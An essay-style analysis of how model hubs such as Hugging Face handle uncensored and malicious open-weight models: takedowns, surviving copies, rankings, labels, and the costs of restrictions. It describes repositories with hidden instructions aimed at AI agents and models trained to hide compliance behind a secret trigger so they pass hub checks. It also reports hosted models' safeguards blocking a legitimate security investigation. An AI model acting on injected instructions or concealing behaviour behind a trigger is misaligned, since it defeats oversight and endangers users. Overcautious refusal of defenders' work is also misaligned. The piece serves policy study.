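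Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the small applications that people can try in a browser, than over models that people download. Spaces run online, so the company could screen requests to them much as the developer of a closed model does. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found almost no safeguards on Spaces against sexual images of people who haven't consented to them. Better screening would stop people from using the worst models with one click, although people could still copy the models.

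### Do the copies survive?

Copies often survive when a site bans a model. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people. Users organised to save them, and more than 5,000 soon reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed the models, which probably helped users save them.

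The evidence about uncensored language models is weaker. One of the three accounts that had published most of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face in 2026, along with its 936 models. 10a Labs says copies of the models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many it found, or whether Hugging Face or the owner deleted the account. The claim is still plausible because the account only compressed other people's models. Deleting it left the originals in place, and anyone with an ordinary computer could compress them again.

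10a Labs argues that action against the few big copiers would reduce the supply more than action against the thousand or so makers. That must be true in the short run, because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The effect would last only until someone else took over, and the work needs little skill. The largest account already has a public queue of requests, so a successor would know what people wanted.

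A recent malware case suggests that even an uncontroversial removal may not reach every site. Hugging Face disabled five harmful model repositories that researchers had found. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the others had hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available on Ollama on November 29, with 173 downloads. He identified it by its SHA-256 value, a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Hubs could share lists of these fingerprints and automatically block exact copies of known files, but they would miss derivatives because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.

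Deleting models can still be worthwhile when copies survive. Many more people began making uncensored models once a program made it easy, so small obstacles evidently put people off. A copy on an obscure site will probably reach fewer people than the original did on the largest hub. No one seems to have measured how much a takedown reduces a model's use.

### Rankings, labels and defaults

A hub can also influence what people choose through its rankings, without deleting anything. Those rankings matter to attackers. In May 2026, someone uploaded malware under a name that resembled a genuine OpenAI release, copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and got it among the top trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that it had more than 200,000 recorded downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Some of those downloads may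 have been automatic or fake. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face's rules forbid offering rewards for likes, which suggests that uploaders are tempted to try.

Model hubs could publish a safety score for each derivative next to its parent's. Cao and colleagues needed only 288 harmful requests to detect large losses in safety, so the test needn't cost much. People who fine-tune carelessly might notice the damage, and others could choose a parent that still refuses harmful requests. The old Open LLM Leaderboard showed that hobbyists will breed models for a published score and will find ways to raise it without improving the model. The test would therefore have to include harmless requests to catch models that refuse everything.

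A published score would also help people find the least restricted models, whose makers already boast about low refusal rates. Labels have the same problem. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that uploaders can mark a model "Not For All Audiences" so that people don't run into violent or sexual content by accident, but some users must use the tag to find that content.

Changing the defaults doesn't have this drawback. Some developers probably use an uncensored model only because it was in Ollama's standard library. If the library offered an equally good model that refuses normally and left the uncensored ones for people to install by hand, those developers might never notice. People who do want an uncensored model would spend an extra minute or two installing it. The switch would have almost no effect on serious criminals, but it could change which models a lot of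 ordinary software uses.

### Whether weak control breeds resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any attempt to control evolving AI, unless it is completely effective, "will select for the capability to circumvent the control" (quoted in Boudry). In the same way, an antibiotic that kills most of a bacterial population leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

They are writing about AI that copies itself, but part of the argument also applies to takedowns. Imagine 100 uncensored models, half with names that advertise cyberattacks and half with vague names. If the hub deletes 40 of the models with explicit names, 60 models are left, and 50 of them (83%) have vague names. New uploaders will see which names survive and choose vague ones too.

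The hub in this example still has 40 fewer uncensored models. The surviving models are no more dangerous than before, since a vague name doesn't change the weights, but they are harder for both researchers and users to find. 10a Labs and others count uncensored models largely by searching for words like "uncensored", so a hub that penalized models for using those words would soon have worse information about what it was hosting.

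Resistance in the weights themselves would be more serious. If a hub automatically tested every upload and rejected models that complied with harmful requests, an uploader could train a model to refuse such requests unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. This model would pass the test, and its descendants could inherit the trigger and pass too. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with French answers showed that such a trigger can even spread from one model to another through training data. There seems to be no evidence of anyone doing this to get past a hub's checks, perhaps because the checks are so weak that nobody needs to.

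Boudry accepts the argument for AI that reproduces in the wild, but denies that the result would be a catastrophe. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, either. He thinks resistant AI could win permanently only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible.

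Boudry's comparison with viruses is only partly reassuring. Antivirus companies protect people by updating the computers that a virus might attack, but no similar update can reach a model on a criminal's laptop. Defenders can still fix the software that the criminal is trying to break into, and they can use AI to look for its flaws. Boudry expects docile, well-aligned AI to do much of this work, which assumes that it will not refuse to help.

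### What broad restrictions would cost

In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use hosted AI models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, partly to keep stolen passwords and other evidence in-house.

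*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the episode to attack the idea that open models are the danger and closed ones the defence. One incident isn't enough to refute that idea. Developers of closed models could give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, and Hugging Face itself says the case isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But the incident does show that safeguards can hinder defenders, which is easy to forget when the discussion is only about attackers.

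Research would suffer too. Cao and colleagues needed access to models' activations to show that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. Bengio and colleagues list access, transparency and reproducible research among the benefits of open weights. However, they also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

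Closed models appeal to governments because they are easier to control. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* points out that a company hosting a model can monitor it and cut people off, but can do neither once the weights are public. So far the United States has mostly avoided forcing this kind of control on open models. A June 2026 executive order set up classified tests of the most capable models' hacking skills and a nominally voluntary review before release.

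A ban on open weights in one country would also leave everyone else's models available. Fortune reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued after the July attack that there was no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models do without difficulty. He was objecting to limits on what models may do, but his argument also applies to limits on publishing them. Most new derivatives of language models already descend from Chinese ones. If American developers stopped releasing weights, that share would rise, and hobbyists' models would inherit whatever safeguards Chinese developers chose to build in.

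Testing each powerful model for the worst its descendants might do would cost much less. Before publishing the weights, the developer would deliberately retrain the model for harm, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and measure how capable it became. The test can miss things, and a developer in a hurry can ignore the result. But a developer that finds something alarming before the weights are public can still filter the data and train again.
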